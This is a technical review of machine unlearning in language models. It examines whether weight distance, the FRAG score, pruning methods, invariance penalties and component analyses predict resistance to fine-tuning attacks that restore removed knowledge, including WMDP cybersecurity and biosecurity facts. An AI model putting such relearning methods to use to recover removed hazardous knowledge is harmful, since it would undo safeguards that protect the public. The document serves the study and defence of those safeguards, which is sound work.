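Barriers may also become less useful as models grow. Cheng and Amiri measured the barriers between pairs of unlearned models on TOFU. The largest barrier was 18.1 when a one-billion-parameter model had to forget 1% of the data, and 0.0 when an eight-billion-parameter model had to forget 10%. Both models in each pair were unlearned, so these results don't directly show how large the barrier is between an unlearned model and its original.

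In one experiment, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two NPO models and three models from a path without barriers between them. When fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the averaged model regained less of WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge than an ordinary NPO model did. They attribute this resistance to a smoother loss around the averaged model. In the vision study, by contrast, resistance was associated with a barrier between the original and unlearned models.

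### Why a larger distance might slow relearning

The theoretical case for distance comes from results on how many steps gradient descent needs. Rosati and colleagues present two of them. Let d be the distance between the model where the attack starts and a solution that it could reach, and let L be a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, the number of steps that is enough to bring the gradient down to a small value ε is

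k = L²d² / ε²

For Nesterov's accelerated version of gradient descent, on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the number of steps that is enough to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is

k = √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

Doubling the distance between the starting weights and a solution quadruples the upper bound on the number of steps for ordinary gradient descent and roughly doubles it for Nesterov's method. So a model that starts farther from a solution may take longer to relearn.

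However, these formulas give a number of steps that is always enough under their assumptions, and a particular attack may need far fewer. Moving the model farther away raises this upper limit but doesn't set a minimum.

The L2 distance that the predictor uses also differs from d. The predictor measures the distance to the original model, while d in the formulas is the distance to a solution that the attack could reach. Any model that can produce the forgotten material is such a solution, and there may be many of those. In the two-weight example, an edit from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) moves the model 2.8 away from the original and puts a barrier between the two models. But the edited model still solves the task, so its distance to the nearest solution is zero.

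The original model is itself one of the models with the forgotten knowledge. The nearest such model therefore can't be farther away than the original:

distance to the nearest model with the knowledge ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

If unlearning moved the weights only a small L2 distance, a model with the knowledge is nearby, namely the original. This may be why the edits that barely moved the image classifiers were so easy to undo. A large distance doesn't rule out such a model nearby, so it isn't a reason to trust an edit.

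Rosati and colleagues also doubt that distance can protect large pretrained models in practice. They point out that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, which keeps the distance small, and that gradient-ascent methods meant to increase it have proved ineffective.

### Distance in language models

Chen and colleagues report L2 distances for all their TOFU models. These are the results for the billion-parameter model after it had to forget 10% of the data, with ΔES measured under the combined attack:

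| Model | L2 distance | Utility before attack | ES before attack | ΔES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.77 | 0.442 | 0.082 | +0.430 |
| NPO | 1.07 | 0.402 | 0.096 | +0.300 |
| RMU | 1.26 | 0.577 | 0.056 | +0.644 |
| Retrained model | 3.26 | 0.593 | 0.060 | +0.010 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 0.408 | 0.062 | +0.059 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | +0.144 |

Selective Pruning moved the model's weights 37 times as far from the original as the retrained model's weights are, yet the pruned model regained 14 times as much as the retrained model during relearning. The retrained model is close to the original because both come from the same pretrained Llama and had a short round of fine-tuning on mostly the same data. It resists relearning because it never learned the answers to be forgotten, which doesn't require its weights to be far from the original's.

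L2 distance gives some information about relearning here. The retrained model lies farther out than the three dense edits, and both pruned models regained less than the dense ones. But on this benchmark the distances fall into two groups, which mainly reflect whether a model was pruned. Pruning sets weights to zero, which is a large change for each weight it touches, while NPO spreads a total distance of about 1 over roughly a billion weights, so a typical weight changes by about 0.00003. Across the 30 healthy checkpoints, the rank correlation between L2 distance and ΔES is only −0.36.

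Among dense edits, distance is a poor guide to resistance. A developer who relied on it would expect models with larger forget sets to be more resistant, because their weights moved further, but they were not. As the forget set grows from 1% to 10% of TOFU, RMU's distance rises from 0.28 to 1.26, but its ΔES stays at 0.64. NPO's distance triples, but its ΔES rises from 0.079 to 0.300, which means it became less resistant. The forget set changes along with the distance, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance.

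Distance predicts resistance better when the method and forget set stay the same and only the strength of the edit changes. Chen and colleagues used FRP to prune between 0.5% and 10% of the MLP weights. As they pruned more, the distance rose from 61 to 178 and ΔES under the retain-only attack fell from 0.055 to 0.026, but utility also fell, from 0.544 to 0.143. As in the image classifiers, stronger edits moved the weights farther and resisted relearning better, but did more damage.

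The most informative test compares different edits at nearly the same distance. Chen and colleagues did this with two pairs of pruned models, again under the combined attack:

| Edit | L2 distance | Utility before attack | ES before attack | ΔES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning, 2.5% of MLP weights | 86.3 | 0.539 | 0.274 | +0.173 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.483 | 0.090 | +0.079 |
| Selective Pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | +0.144 |
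| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.366 | 0.054 | +0.049 |

At a distance of about 120, Selective Pruning regained almost three times as much as FRP. Both methods zero weights in the same kind of layer, so neither distance nor the general type of edit can explain the difference. Damage might explain some of it, because the FRP model's utility is much lower, below the cut-off of about 0.47 that the 20% rule of Dorna and colleagues would set. The pair at distances of 86 and 89 is better evidence because both models pass that rule. Under the L2 predictor, they should be almost equally resistant, but FRP regained less than half as much as Selective Pruning. Their utilities still differ by about 0.06.

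Distances also can't be compared directly across models of different sizes. If every weight changes by the same amount, the distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, so no fixed distance could serve as a general threshold for resistance. In the three-billion-parameter Llama, the retrained model is 5.3 from the original, and Selective Pruning moves the weights by 192.

### Random noise

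Noise can move a model's weights far without any unlearning. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The noise did not depend on the forget or retain data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 moved the weights a distance of 404, close to FRP's 443 and far more than RMU's 26.

The noisy model had unlearned almost nothing. It answered 56.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original model. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell more, from 78.8% to 74.0%. Fine-tuning the noisy model on retain data lowered its cybersecurity accuracy to 53.5%. A predictor based on distance would rate this model as highly resistant, and its ΔAcc (the change in accuracy after the attack) would appear to support that rating.

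This shows that distance alone is not enough to predict resistance to relearning, but the objection is limited because the noisy model would fail an ordinary test of forgetting before any attack. The matched pairs of pruned models are stronger evidence against relying on distance, because a test of forgetting wouldn't exclude them so easily.

For one Qwen model, distance did correctly predict resistance to relearning. GradDiff moved the weights farther than any other edit, by 507, and cut cybersecurity accuracy to 24.5%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on retain data raised it to only 27.5%. Chen and colleagues mark this model as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking. But it scored 72.6% on MMLU before the attack and 69.3% after it, while FRP, which they include, scored 66.8% and 70.7%. Excluding their gradient-ascent model makes sense, because it scored only 27.0% on MMLU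 before the attack, but they don't explain why they also count GradDiff as degenerate.

The noise result seems to conflict with the vision study, where one of the most resistant methods began by adding noise. The difference is probably due to the training that followed. Siddiqui and colleagues trained their noisy network on the retain set for 100 passes, a third as many as in the original training. The noise damaged everything the network had learned, and the training rebuilt only what the network could learn from the retain set. This approach is well suited to forgetting atypical pictures, because the other pictures do little to help a network classify them.

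Chen and colleagues did no such rebuilding. After adding the noise, they trained the model only during the attack, which was a single pass over retain data. The noisy model then scored 4.6 percentage points lower on cybersecurity and 4.0 points lower on MMLU than the unedited model given the same fine-tuning. The noise had therefore reduced cybersecurity and general knowledge by about the same amount, with no sign of selective forgetting.

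If this explanation is right, the resistance in the vision study came from partial retraining, and the large distance was a side effect. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that shows how distance and retraining are connected. It repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, which amounts to weight decay plus noise. With enough repetitions, the weights become like those of an untrained network, so training on the retain set would be retraining from scratch.

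*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, UNDO, starts with a model that a standard method has already unlearned. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the model the noise replaces, and β sets the scale of the noise. It then trains the damaged model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. This training stops when the damaged model reaches 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or after one full pass over the pretraining data.

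A higher α made the models more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took proportionally more computation. The effect of β was less consistent. Raising either number moves the weights farther before the repair begins, so distance alone doesn't explain the results. The share of the old model that the method overwrites seems to matter more. The repair uses the unlearned model as a teacher, and that model no longer shows the removed knowledge, so the repair should bring back little of it.

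### Closeness to the retrained model

Earlier work on unlearning used weight distance for the opposite purpose. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) argues that unlearning methods should minimise the L2 distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one, which it calls the *verification error*. This is because, under certain assumptions, a small verification error also limits many other measures of how much the two models' weights differ.

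Verification error can't serve as an attack-free predictor because it requires the retrained model. Thudi and colleagues also point out that there is no single retrained model. Two training runs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order can end with different weights because of tiny numerical differences. They therefore derive an approximation of verification error that doesn't need the retrained model. They also propose a penalty that limits how far the weights move during the original training, so that later unlearning can get closer to the retrained model.

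The two uses of distance can rank the same edits in opposite orders. The retrained billion-parameter TOFU model lies 3.3 from the original. Selective Pruning moved the weights by 120.1, so by the triangle inequality its model is at least 116.8 from the retrained one. NPO moved them by only 1.1, so its model is at most 4.3 from the retrained one. NPO therefore ranks much better by verification error (distance from the retrained model), while Selective Pruning ranks much better by distance from the original. In the combined attack, Selective Pruning regained 0.144 and NPO regained 0.300, both far more than the retrained model's 0.010.

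Cheng and Amiri compared unlearned and retrained models by following the straight path between their weights. On TOFU, NPO was the only method they tested with a smooth path to the retrained model under measures of forgetting. They take this as a sign that the two models work in similar ways. NPO's results in the relearning attacks by Chen and colleagues suggest that this similarity doesn't give the two models similar resistance to relearning. The original model, which was trained on all the answers, is only 3.3 away from the retrained model, so being within 4.3 of the retrained model doesn't show that an edit has removed the answers.

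## Does it matter which weights the edit changes?

L2 distance counts a weight change of 0.01 the same whether the model uses that weight to recall one invented author's birthplace or to write grammatical English. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why distance predicts relearning so poorly. In their view, an edit resists relearning if it changes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set (*forget-critical* weights) and spares those that matter more for the retain set (*retain-critical* weights). Both terms are relative, because nearly every weight matters to some degree for both sets.

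Their predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures how much better an edit matches the forget-critical weights than the retain-critical ones.

### Computing the score

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers by a weight matrix W. Each position in the list is an *input channel*, and the number at that position for a given token is the channel's activation. The weight W_ij connects input channel j to output i.

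FRAG's measure of importance comes from Wanda, a method for making models smaller. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the overall activation of its input channel and removes the weights with the smallest products. The reasoning is that even a large weight has little effect if its input is nearly always close to zero. Chen and colleagues adapt this to compare two kinds of text:

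1. Run samples from the forget set and the retain set through the original model. They use 128 sequences of 256 tokens from each.
2. Calculate an activation norm for each input channel on each set. For one sequence, this is the square root of the summed squares of the channel's activations. Averaging over the sequences gives x_f for forget text and x_r for retain text.
3. Give each weight two importance scores, F = |W|·x_f/(x_r + ε) and R = |W|·x_r/(x_f + ε). The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero.
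4. Subtract the original weights from the unlearned ones and square each difference, which gives D = (ΔW)².
5. Calculate the cosine similarity of D with each set of importance scores, A_f = cos(F, D) and A_r = cos(R, D).
6. Subtract: FRAG = A_f − A_r.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions:

cos(F, D) = ΣFD / (√ΣF² · √ΣD²)

None of the numbers are negative, so each cosine lies between 0 and 1 and FRAG lies between −1 and 1. The sums cover seven matrices in every block of the network, four from attention and three from the MLP. Chen and colleagues take one cosine over all of them because averaging separate cosines for each layer would ignore that some layers matter more than others.

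Take three weights of size 1, each with its own input channel. The channels have norms of 4, 1 and 1 on forget text and 1, 1 and 4 on retain text. Ignoring ε, F = (4, 1, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 1, 4). These are the scores for three possible edits:

| Edit | D | L2 distance | A_f | A_r | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first weight | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.06 | +0.91 |
| Remove the third weight | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.97 | −0.91 |
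| Remove all three | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

Removing only the first weight moves the model as far as removing only the third, but the two edits get opposite scores. Removing all three weights moves the model farther, but the score is zero because that edit matches both kinds of importance equally well.

FRAG ignores the overall size of an edit and the sign of each weight change. In the same example, changing the first weight by only 0.001 would also score +0.91, because a cosine depends on proportions, not size. A high FRAG is therefore no evidence that the edit was strong enough to remove anything, so forgetting has to be tested separately. Because the changes are squared, doubling the first weight scores the same as removing it, although doubling it would presumably strengthen whatever it contributes to the forgotten answers.

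The importance scores create another limit. Dividing F by R gives roughly (x_f/x_r)², because the weight's own value cancels out. Whether a weight counts as forget-critical therefore depends only on its input channel, not on what its output does later in the network, and all weights on the same channel get the same classification.

The choice of weights affects comparisons between pruning methods. Selective Pruning, introduced in *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), deletes an MLP neuron by zeroing its incoming and outgoing weights. The neuron is the input channel for its outgoing weights, so zeroing them raises FRAG if the neuron responds mainly to forget text. The incoming weights connect to every channel that feeds the MLP, whether forget text or retain text uses it more, so zeroing them adds little. In Llama models, two-thirds of a neuron's weights are incoming.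 Selective Pruning scores well below Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, but some of that difference may come from how FRAG classifies weights rather than from worse targeting.

### Why the retain term is needed

A_f alone is not enough to predict resistance, even though F already has retain activations in its denominator. The random noise that Chen and colleagues added to the Qwen model had an A_f of about 38%, compared with 22% for their pruned model, so a predictor that used only A_f would rate the random damage as the more resistant edit.

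The noise scores so high mainly because it changes every MLP weight. Suppose all the weights in a model had the same size and importance, so there was nothing to target. Removing 3% of them would give a cosine of √0.03, or about 0.17, while adding Gaussian noise to all of them would give 1/√3, or about 0.58. A high A_f can therefore just mean that an edit is widespread. But a widespread edit also raises A_r, so subtracting A_r removes most of this effect. The noise has a FRAG of 0.4%, compared with 9.2% for the pruned model.

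Chen and colleagues write that dense edits get low scores because they align only weakly with the important weights, but the noise result suggests another reason. Noise is the most diffuse edit possible, yet it has a high cosine with both kinds of importance. Its FRAG is low because the two cosines are nearly equal, and the same may be true of methods such as NPO.

The retain term also keeps edits from scoring high when they remove large weights that both sets need. Suppose the example had a fourth weight of size 8, with a norm of 1 on both kinds of text, so that F = 8 and R = 8. Removing it would give an A_f of 0.89, twice the 0.44 from removing the first weight, because it is large. After subtracting the retain term, removing the fourth weight scores 0 and removing the first scores +0.42.

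This happens in real models too. In one test on the billion-parameter Llama, Chen and colleagues zeroed the 3% of MLP weights with the highest |W|·r, where r is the ratio of forget to retain activation. This product is the same quantity as F. Utility fell to 0.000, and FRAG was only 0.1%.

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) describes a simpler version of the problem in image models. Zeroing every weight that matters at all for the forget set would make the model forget it, but would also ruin performance on everything else, because most of those weights also matter for the other data.

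### Why the location of an edit might affect relearning

FRAG could correlate with resistance without anyone knowing why. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how fine-tuning changes a linear layer. Output i of the layer is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

where x_j is the activation of input channel j. For one token, the gradient of the loss L with respect to a weight is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

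A weight's gradient is the product of the loss's sensitivity to the layer's output and the weight's input activation. If that input is zero on all the text the attacker uses, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning on that text cannot repair the weight. An edit to weights whose inputs are active on forgotten content but not on retain data should therefore survive fine-tuning on retain data alone.

In the three-weight example, retain text activates the third channel four times as strongly as the first. If the loss is equally sensitive to the outputs, plain gradient descent changes the first weight a quarter as much as the third, so an edit to the first weight will last longer, though not forever. The formula also shows that pruning a weight to zero doesn't freeze it. The gradient doesn't contain W_ij itself, so the weight can grow back whenever its input channel is active.

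The choice of optimiser weakens this argument considerably. Chen and colleagues run most of their attacks with AdamW, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If one weight's gradients are always four times smaller than another's, the factor of four cancels and AdamW moves both weights by about the same amount. The protection would hold only for channels that are almost inactive on retain text. FRAG measures the ratio of forget to retain activation, which can be high even when a channel is still active on retain text.

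Chen and colleagues' optimiser comparison can't settle the question, because plain SGD, which doesn't rescale gradients, recovered almost nothing from any of the models. A more direct test would measure how far the edited weights move during an attack, but they don't report this.

Retain data may also activate many of the same channels as forget data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that fine-tuning on harmless text brings back forgotten knowledge mainly when the text's sentences are structured like those in the forgotten material, even if the topic is different. Such text produces representations and gradients that align with those of the forgotten content. TOFU's forget and retain sets both consist of questions and answers about invented authors, so they probably share many channels.

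A channel that is silent at first may become active during the attack. The argument is first-order, so it describes the effect of a very small step from the current weights, but an attack takes many steps, and each one changes the activations in later layers. FRAG also measures activations in the original model, while the attack starts from the unlearned one. Any edit to an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, and RMU deliberately changes the activations on forget text.

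Knowledge can also return through weights that the edit did not change. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) studied models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. The researchers pruned neurons that represented important concepts, then retrained the models until they performed as well as before. Retraining redistributed the lost concepts across the network, and neurons came to represent a mixture of old and new concepts.

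Selective Pruning is a clearer example. When a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, its activation is zero, so the outgoing weights get no gradient. The incoming weights get none either, because the gradient would have to pass back through the outgoing weights. No fine-tuning attack can therefore restore the neuron. Yet the pruned billion-parameter model regained some of the answers under the combined attack. If Chen and colleagues deleted neurons in this way, all of that recovery came from other weights. The model had probably kept some of the knowledge elsewhere, since its ES before the attack was about twice the retrained model's.

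The most basic difficulty, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that forget data reactivates the channels that retain data leaves silent, so the edited weights get gradients again. They therefore test FRAG mainly under the combined attack, which includes forget data. This is a more demanding test of the score, but if FRAG predicts resistance well under that attack, silent channels can't be the main reason. A simpler possibility is that edits with a high FRAG remove more of the stored knowledge, leaving less for any attack to revive.

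### Building an edit on the same principle

If the location of an edit matters, it should be possible to design an edit that better resists relearning. Chen and colleagues try this with Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets selected weights to zero and does no further training. For each MLP matrix, FRP calculates F and R as FRAG does, but from 400 sequences per set. It needs more data because noise in the activations can change which weights it selects, while FRAG's cosine averages out much of that noise.

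FRP then ranks the weights within each row of the matrix, which contains all the weights that feed one output. The largest value gets the highest rank. Each weight receives the score

S = rank(F) − β·rank(R) + λ·rank(|W|)

The first term raises the score of forget-critical weights, and the second lowers the score of retain-critical ones. The third raises the score of large weights, because removing them has a noticeable effect. FRP zeroes the highest-scoring fraction of each row, usually 3%. Every row loses the same share, even if its output is unrelated to the forgotten material, which may be one reason FRP lowers utility.

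*ConceptPrune* (2024) took a similar approach with image generators. It removed a chosen concept by pruning the weights with the highest Wanda scores in each row, whereas ordinary compression prunes those with the lowest.

The printed FRP formula probably didn't produce the published results. In the four-weight example, where 4 is the highest rank, the large fourth weight ranks 4 by both F and R, while the first weight ranks 3 by F and 1 by R. With λ at zero, their scores are 4 − 4β and 3 − β, so FRP would remove the first weight before the fourth only if β were greater than one third. The main results use values of β between 0 and 0.15, and a positive λ would favour the large weight even more. With those settings, the formula would mostly select the kind of large, shared weights whose removal ruined the model in the |W|·r test.

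The measured distances also support this. Removing the top 3% of weights by |W|·r moved the billion-parameter model by 236, while removing the same share by FRP moved it by 111. The weights FRP removed must therefore have been less than half as large, on a root-mean-square average. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that gives larger weights higher scores both through F and through its last term.

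The preprint's main text and appendix also use β differently. A higher β preserves more utility in the main results, as expected of a penalty on retain-critical weights, but lowers utility in the appendix. The appendix also describes FRP as combining the ranks of r and |W|. The same billion-parameter results appear with β = 0.00 in the main text and β = 0.05 in the appendix. Chen and colleagues never give a value for λ.

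The most likely explanation is that FRP ranks weights by the activation ratio r alone, not by F, and that the appendix uses β for the coefficient on weight size that the main text calls λ. FRP would then select mainly by input channel and only slightly favor larger weights. That still fits the principle behind FRAG, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the released code rather than rely on the formula.

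### Earlier methods that choose weights

Researchers were choosing which weights to edit before anyone used that choice to predict relearning. Selective Pruning recalculates its neuron scores after each round of pruning, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD; Foster and colleagues) uses Fisher information, which estimates from squared gradients how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. SSD compares each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for all the training data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the forget set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to find influential weights in image models and directs the unlearning to them.

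WAGLE, from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, does something similar for language models. It limits an existing method such as NPO to a chosen subset of weights and keeps the rest fixed. The score for a weight θ is

S = θ·g_f − (1/γ)·g_r·g_f

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight. The first term estimates how much the forget loss would respond if the weight were scaled up or down. The second adjusts for the effect of keeping the retain loss low.

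The constant γ, which is unrelated to FRAG, changes which weights this score selects. On TOFU, Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth, which multiplies the second term by a million. That term probably dominates, so the score favours weights with large gradients for both sets instead of sparing retain-critical weights. This may work because WAGLE keeps training on retain data while it adjusts the selected weights, whereas FRP removes them.

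Their experiments show that the choice of weights can matter a great deal for the edit itself. These are results for NPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of TOFU. Each figure averages several measures, and higher is better:

| Weights that NPO could change | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| Random subset | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| Subset chosen by Wanda | 0.329 | 0.863 |
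| Subset chosen by WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 |

All the options except Wanda produced about the same amount of forgetting, but the random subset did much more damage than WAGLE's. Editing Wanda's subset, which was chosen without regard to the forget data, barely increased forgetting from the original model's score of 0.245. With GradDiff instead of NPO, the choice between WAGLE's subset, a random one and all the weights made much less difference, and utility was between 0.809 and 0.813 for all three.

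The benefit of choosing which weights to edit also depends on how separately the model stores the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the ability to write code from OPT, a family of language models from Meta. In the largest version they tested, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. The invented authors in TOFU are likely to be even harder to separate from each other, which would limit how selective an edit can be.

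Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They didn't retrain their pruned models to test this, because of the cost, but they say retraining is a good way to find out how thoroughly a behaviour has been removed.

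## Do the angle, the rank or the curvature of an edit predict more?

Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation with ΔES of −0.78 for FRAG, compared with −0.36 for L2 distance. Other researchers have linked resistance to an edit's direction, its rank, or the curvature of the loss around the edited model. They mostly wanted to explain why some edits last or to design edits that last longer, so they tended to compare only a few methods. Their results rarely show whether a score would rank many models correctly.

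### The angle between the edit and later training

Fine-tuning can move an unlearned model's weights back towards the original, further away from it, or in some unrelated direction. With all the weights treated as one long vector, the unlearning edit is τᵤ = θᵤ − θ₀ and the change from later fine-tuning is τₐ = θₐ − θᵤ. The direction of fine-tuning relative to the edit can be measured by their cosine similarity, cos(τᵤ, τₐ). FRAG also uses cosine similarity, but it compares the edit with the importance of the weights and ignores the signs of the changes. cos(τᵤ, τₐ) keeps the signs, so it can be negative.

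A value of −1 means fine-tuning moves the weights straight back along the edit, 0 means it moves them at right angles to the edit, and a positive value means it moves them further in the edit's direction.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this angle to explain why unlearning with its method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), outlasts unlearning with NPO. ILU adds a penalty to an existing method such as NPO or RMU. The penalty is calculated on unrelated data, by default the school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. ILU multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1, calculates how the loss on the maths problems would respond to a change in that factor, and penalises the square of the response. A small response suggests that changing the model, at least in this one respect, would do little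 to reduce that loss.

Researchers used NPO and ILU to remove WMDP's biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each unlearned model. The cosine between the unlearning edit and the weight change from fine-tuning was −0.41 for NPO and +0.09 for ILU, so fine-tuning partly reversed NPO's edit but moved the weights almost at right angles to ILU's.

The accuracies are consistent with this, but the difference is small. Averaged over six fine-tuning tasks unrelated to biosecurity, the NPO model's accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 48% to 53%, while the ILU model's stayed at 44%. The difference was much larger on MUSE's news articles. After fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles, the NPO model's score for word-for-word recall rose from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the 58.4 it had before unlearning, while the ILU model's score stayed at 0.

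The published angles are two cosines from two NPO models, which are too few to show that the angle predicts anything. The RMU models would have made a better test, because RMU with ILU and RMU without it both started at 32% accuracy but averaged 35% and 58%, respectively, during fine-tuning.

Another pair of angles supports the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues also compare the change from fine-tuning after unlearning with the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model, and they treat a positive cosine as a sign that the forgotten knowledge is coming back. The cosine is +0.16 for NPO and +0.36 for ILU, so ILU does worse on this test. They base their explanation on the first comparison and don't address this result.

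The cosine also leaves out how far the fine-tuning goes. The share of the edit that it reverses is

−cos(τᵤ, τₐ) × ‖τₐ‖ / ‖τᵤ‖

If the cosine between the fine-tuning update and the edit is −0.41, fine-tuning reverses 41% of the edit when it moves the weights as far as the edit did, and 4% when it moves them a tenth as far.

Wang and colleagues' version of the angle requires θₐ, the weights after fine-tuning, so one can't compute it without running the attack first. Anyone who has those weights can test directly whether the knowledge came back.

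A gradient might replace the run. Let g be the gradient of the attack's loss at the unlearned model. The first step of plain gradient descent moves the weights along −g, so the cosine between −g and τᵤ gives the starting angle and requires only one backward pass. If only the sign is needed, it can be estimated without a backward pass. The product g · τᵤ is the slope of the loss at the unlearned end of the straight path from the original model, and comparing the loss of the unlearned model with that of a blend containing 1% of the original gives an estimate of it. A positive slope means that moving back towards the original lowers the attack's loss.

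This is only a suggestion, and Wang and colleagues don't report testing it. With forget data the slope will nearly always be positive, since unlearning raises the loss on that data, so only its size could distinguish models. AdamW's first step roughly follows the sign of each weight's gradient and ignores its size, so the calculation would have to do the same. The first step may also be a poor guide to where the weights are after several hundred steps. But the score would have a separate value for each attack, which might suit a model like RMU that resists two attacks and fails under a third.

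### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues look for the important directions in a model's activations instead of its weights. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis to the activations in its MLP layers. This finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. The few directions that account for nearly all the variation are the *dominant components*, and the many others are the *minor components*.

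For each component, they calculate its share of the total change that unlearning makes to the activations (the change ratio) and the part of that change that relearning reverses:

recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after relearning) / (value after unlearning − original value)

If the activation along some component is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery ratio is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or about 0.88. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change in the minor components.

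They also derive an approximate formula for this. After T steps of relearning,

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component and c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant component and 5% of the change in the minor one. Reversing 90% takes about 23 steps for the first and 2,300 for the second. The derivation assumes that the network responds to small weight changes as if it were linear, and that the attacker's data vary along much the same components as the forget set.

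The practical proposal that follows is Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which strips the dominant components out of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters them out of the gradients instead, and the two can work together. Xiao and colleagues tested both with the held-out attack of Deeb and Roger, which fine-tunes on some of the forgotten facts and tests the others. The fairest comparisons are between edits with nearly the same accuracy before the attack:

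| Forgotten facts | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Dates of events | RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% |

MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of the MLP layers to right angles with what they were.

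MCU made almost no difference to plain RMU on cybersecurity, and it helped by three or four percentage points in the other two pairs. Some of the paper's larger gains are harder to interpret because the models started at different accuracies. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut the rise in accuracy from 17.0 points to 5.7. But the model without MCU started at 20.2%, which is below chance, and the model with it started at 25.9%. That difference accounts for about half of the apparent gain.

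A control experiment gives better evidence that the dominant components matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the 32 dominant components, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% when they removed nothing. Removing the next 32 components or 32 random directions left it almost unchanged, at 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. The results are somewhat erratic, though. On biosecurity, removing two components gave 36.7% after relearning, which was worse than removing none, while removing four gave 24.3%.

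These experiments test a way of designing edits. To turn the idea into a predictor, one could run the original and unlearned models on forget text and calculate how much of the change falls on dominant components, which needs no attack. But Xiao and colleagues argue that gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all change the components roughly in proportion to their variance. If so, all three would get similar scores, even though RMU regained more than twice as much as NPO under Chen and colleagues' combined attack on the billion-parameter model. The score might only detect edits designed to avoid the dominant components.

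### Edits of low rank

The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions it contains. In a rank-one change, every row is a multiple of the same row. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but about 8,000 numbers can describe a rank-one change to it.

Few real updates have an exact low rank, so a graded measure is more useful. A standard one, the stable rank, comes from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the size of the change along each independent direction, largest first:

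stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A change with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, so it is nearly rank one. Singular values of 10, 10 and 10 give a stable rank of 3. Computing the stable rank requires only the two checkpoints and no text.

The unlearning method LUNAR retrains one matrix so that the model outputs statements of ignorance instead of the answers, and the resulting update is nearly rank one. In an informal test on synthetic legal contracts, undoing the update restored the knowledge. The rest of the network must still have held the answers, and the update had only prevented their retrieval.

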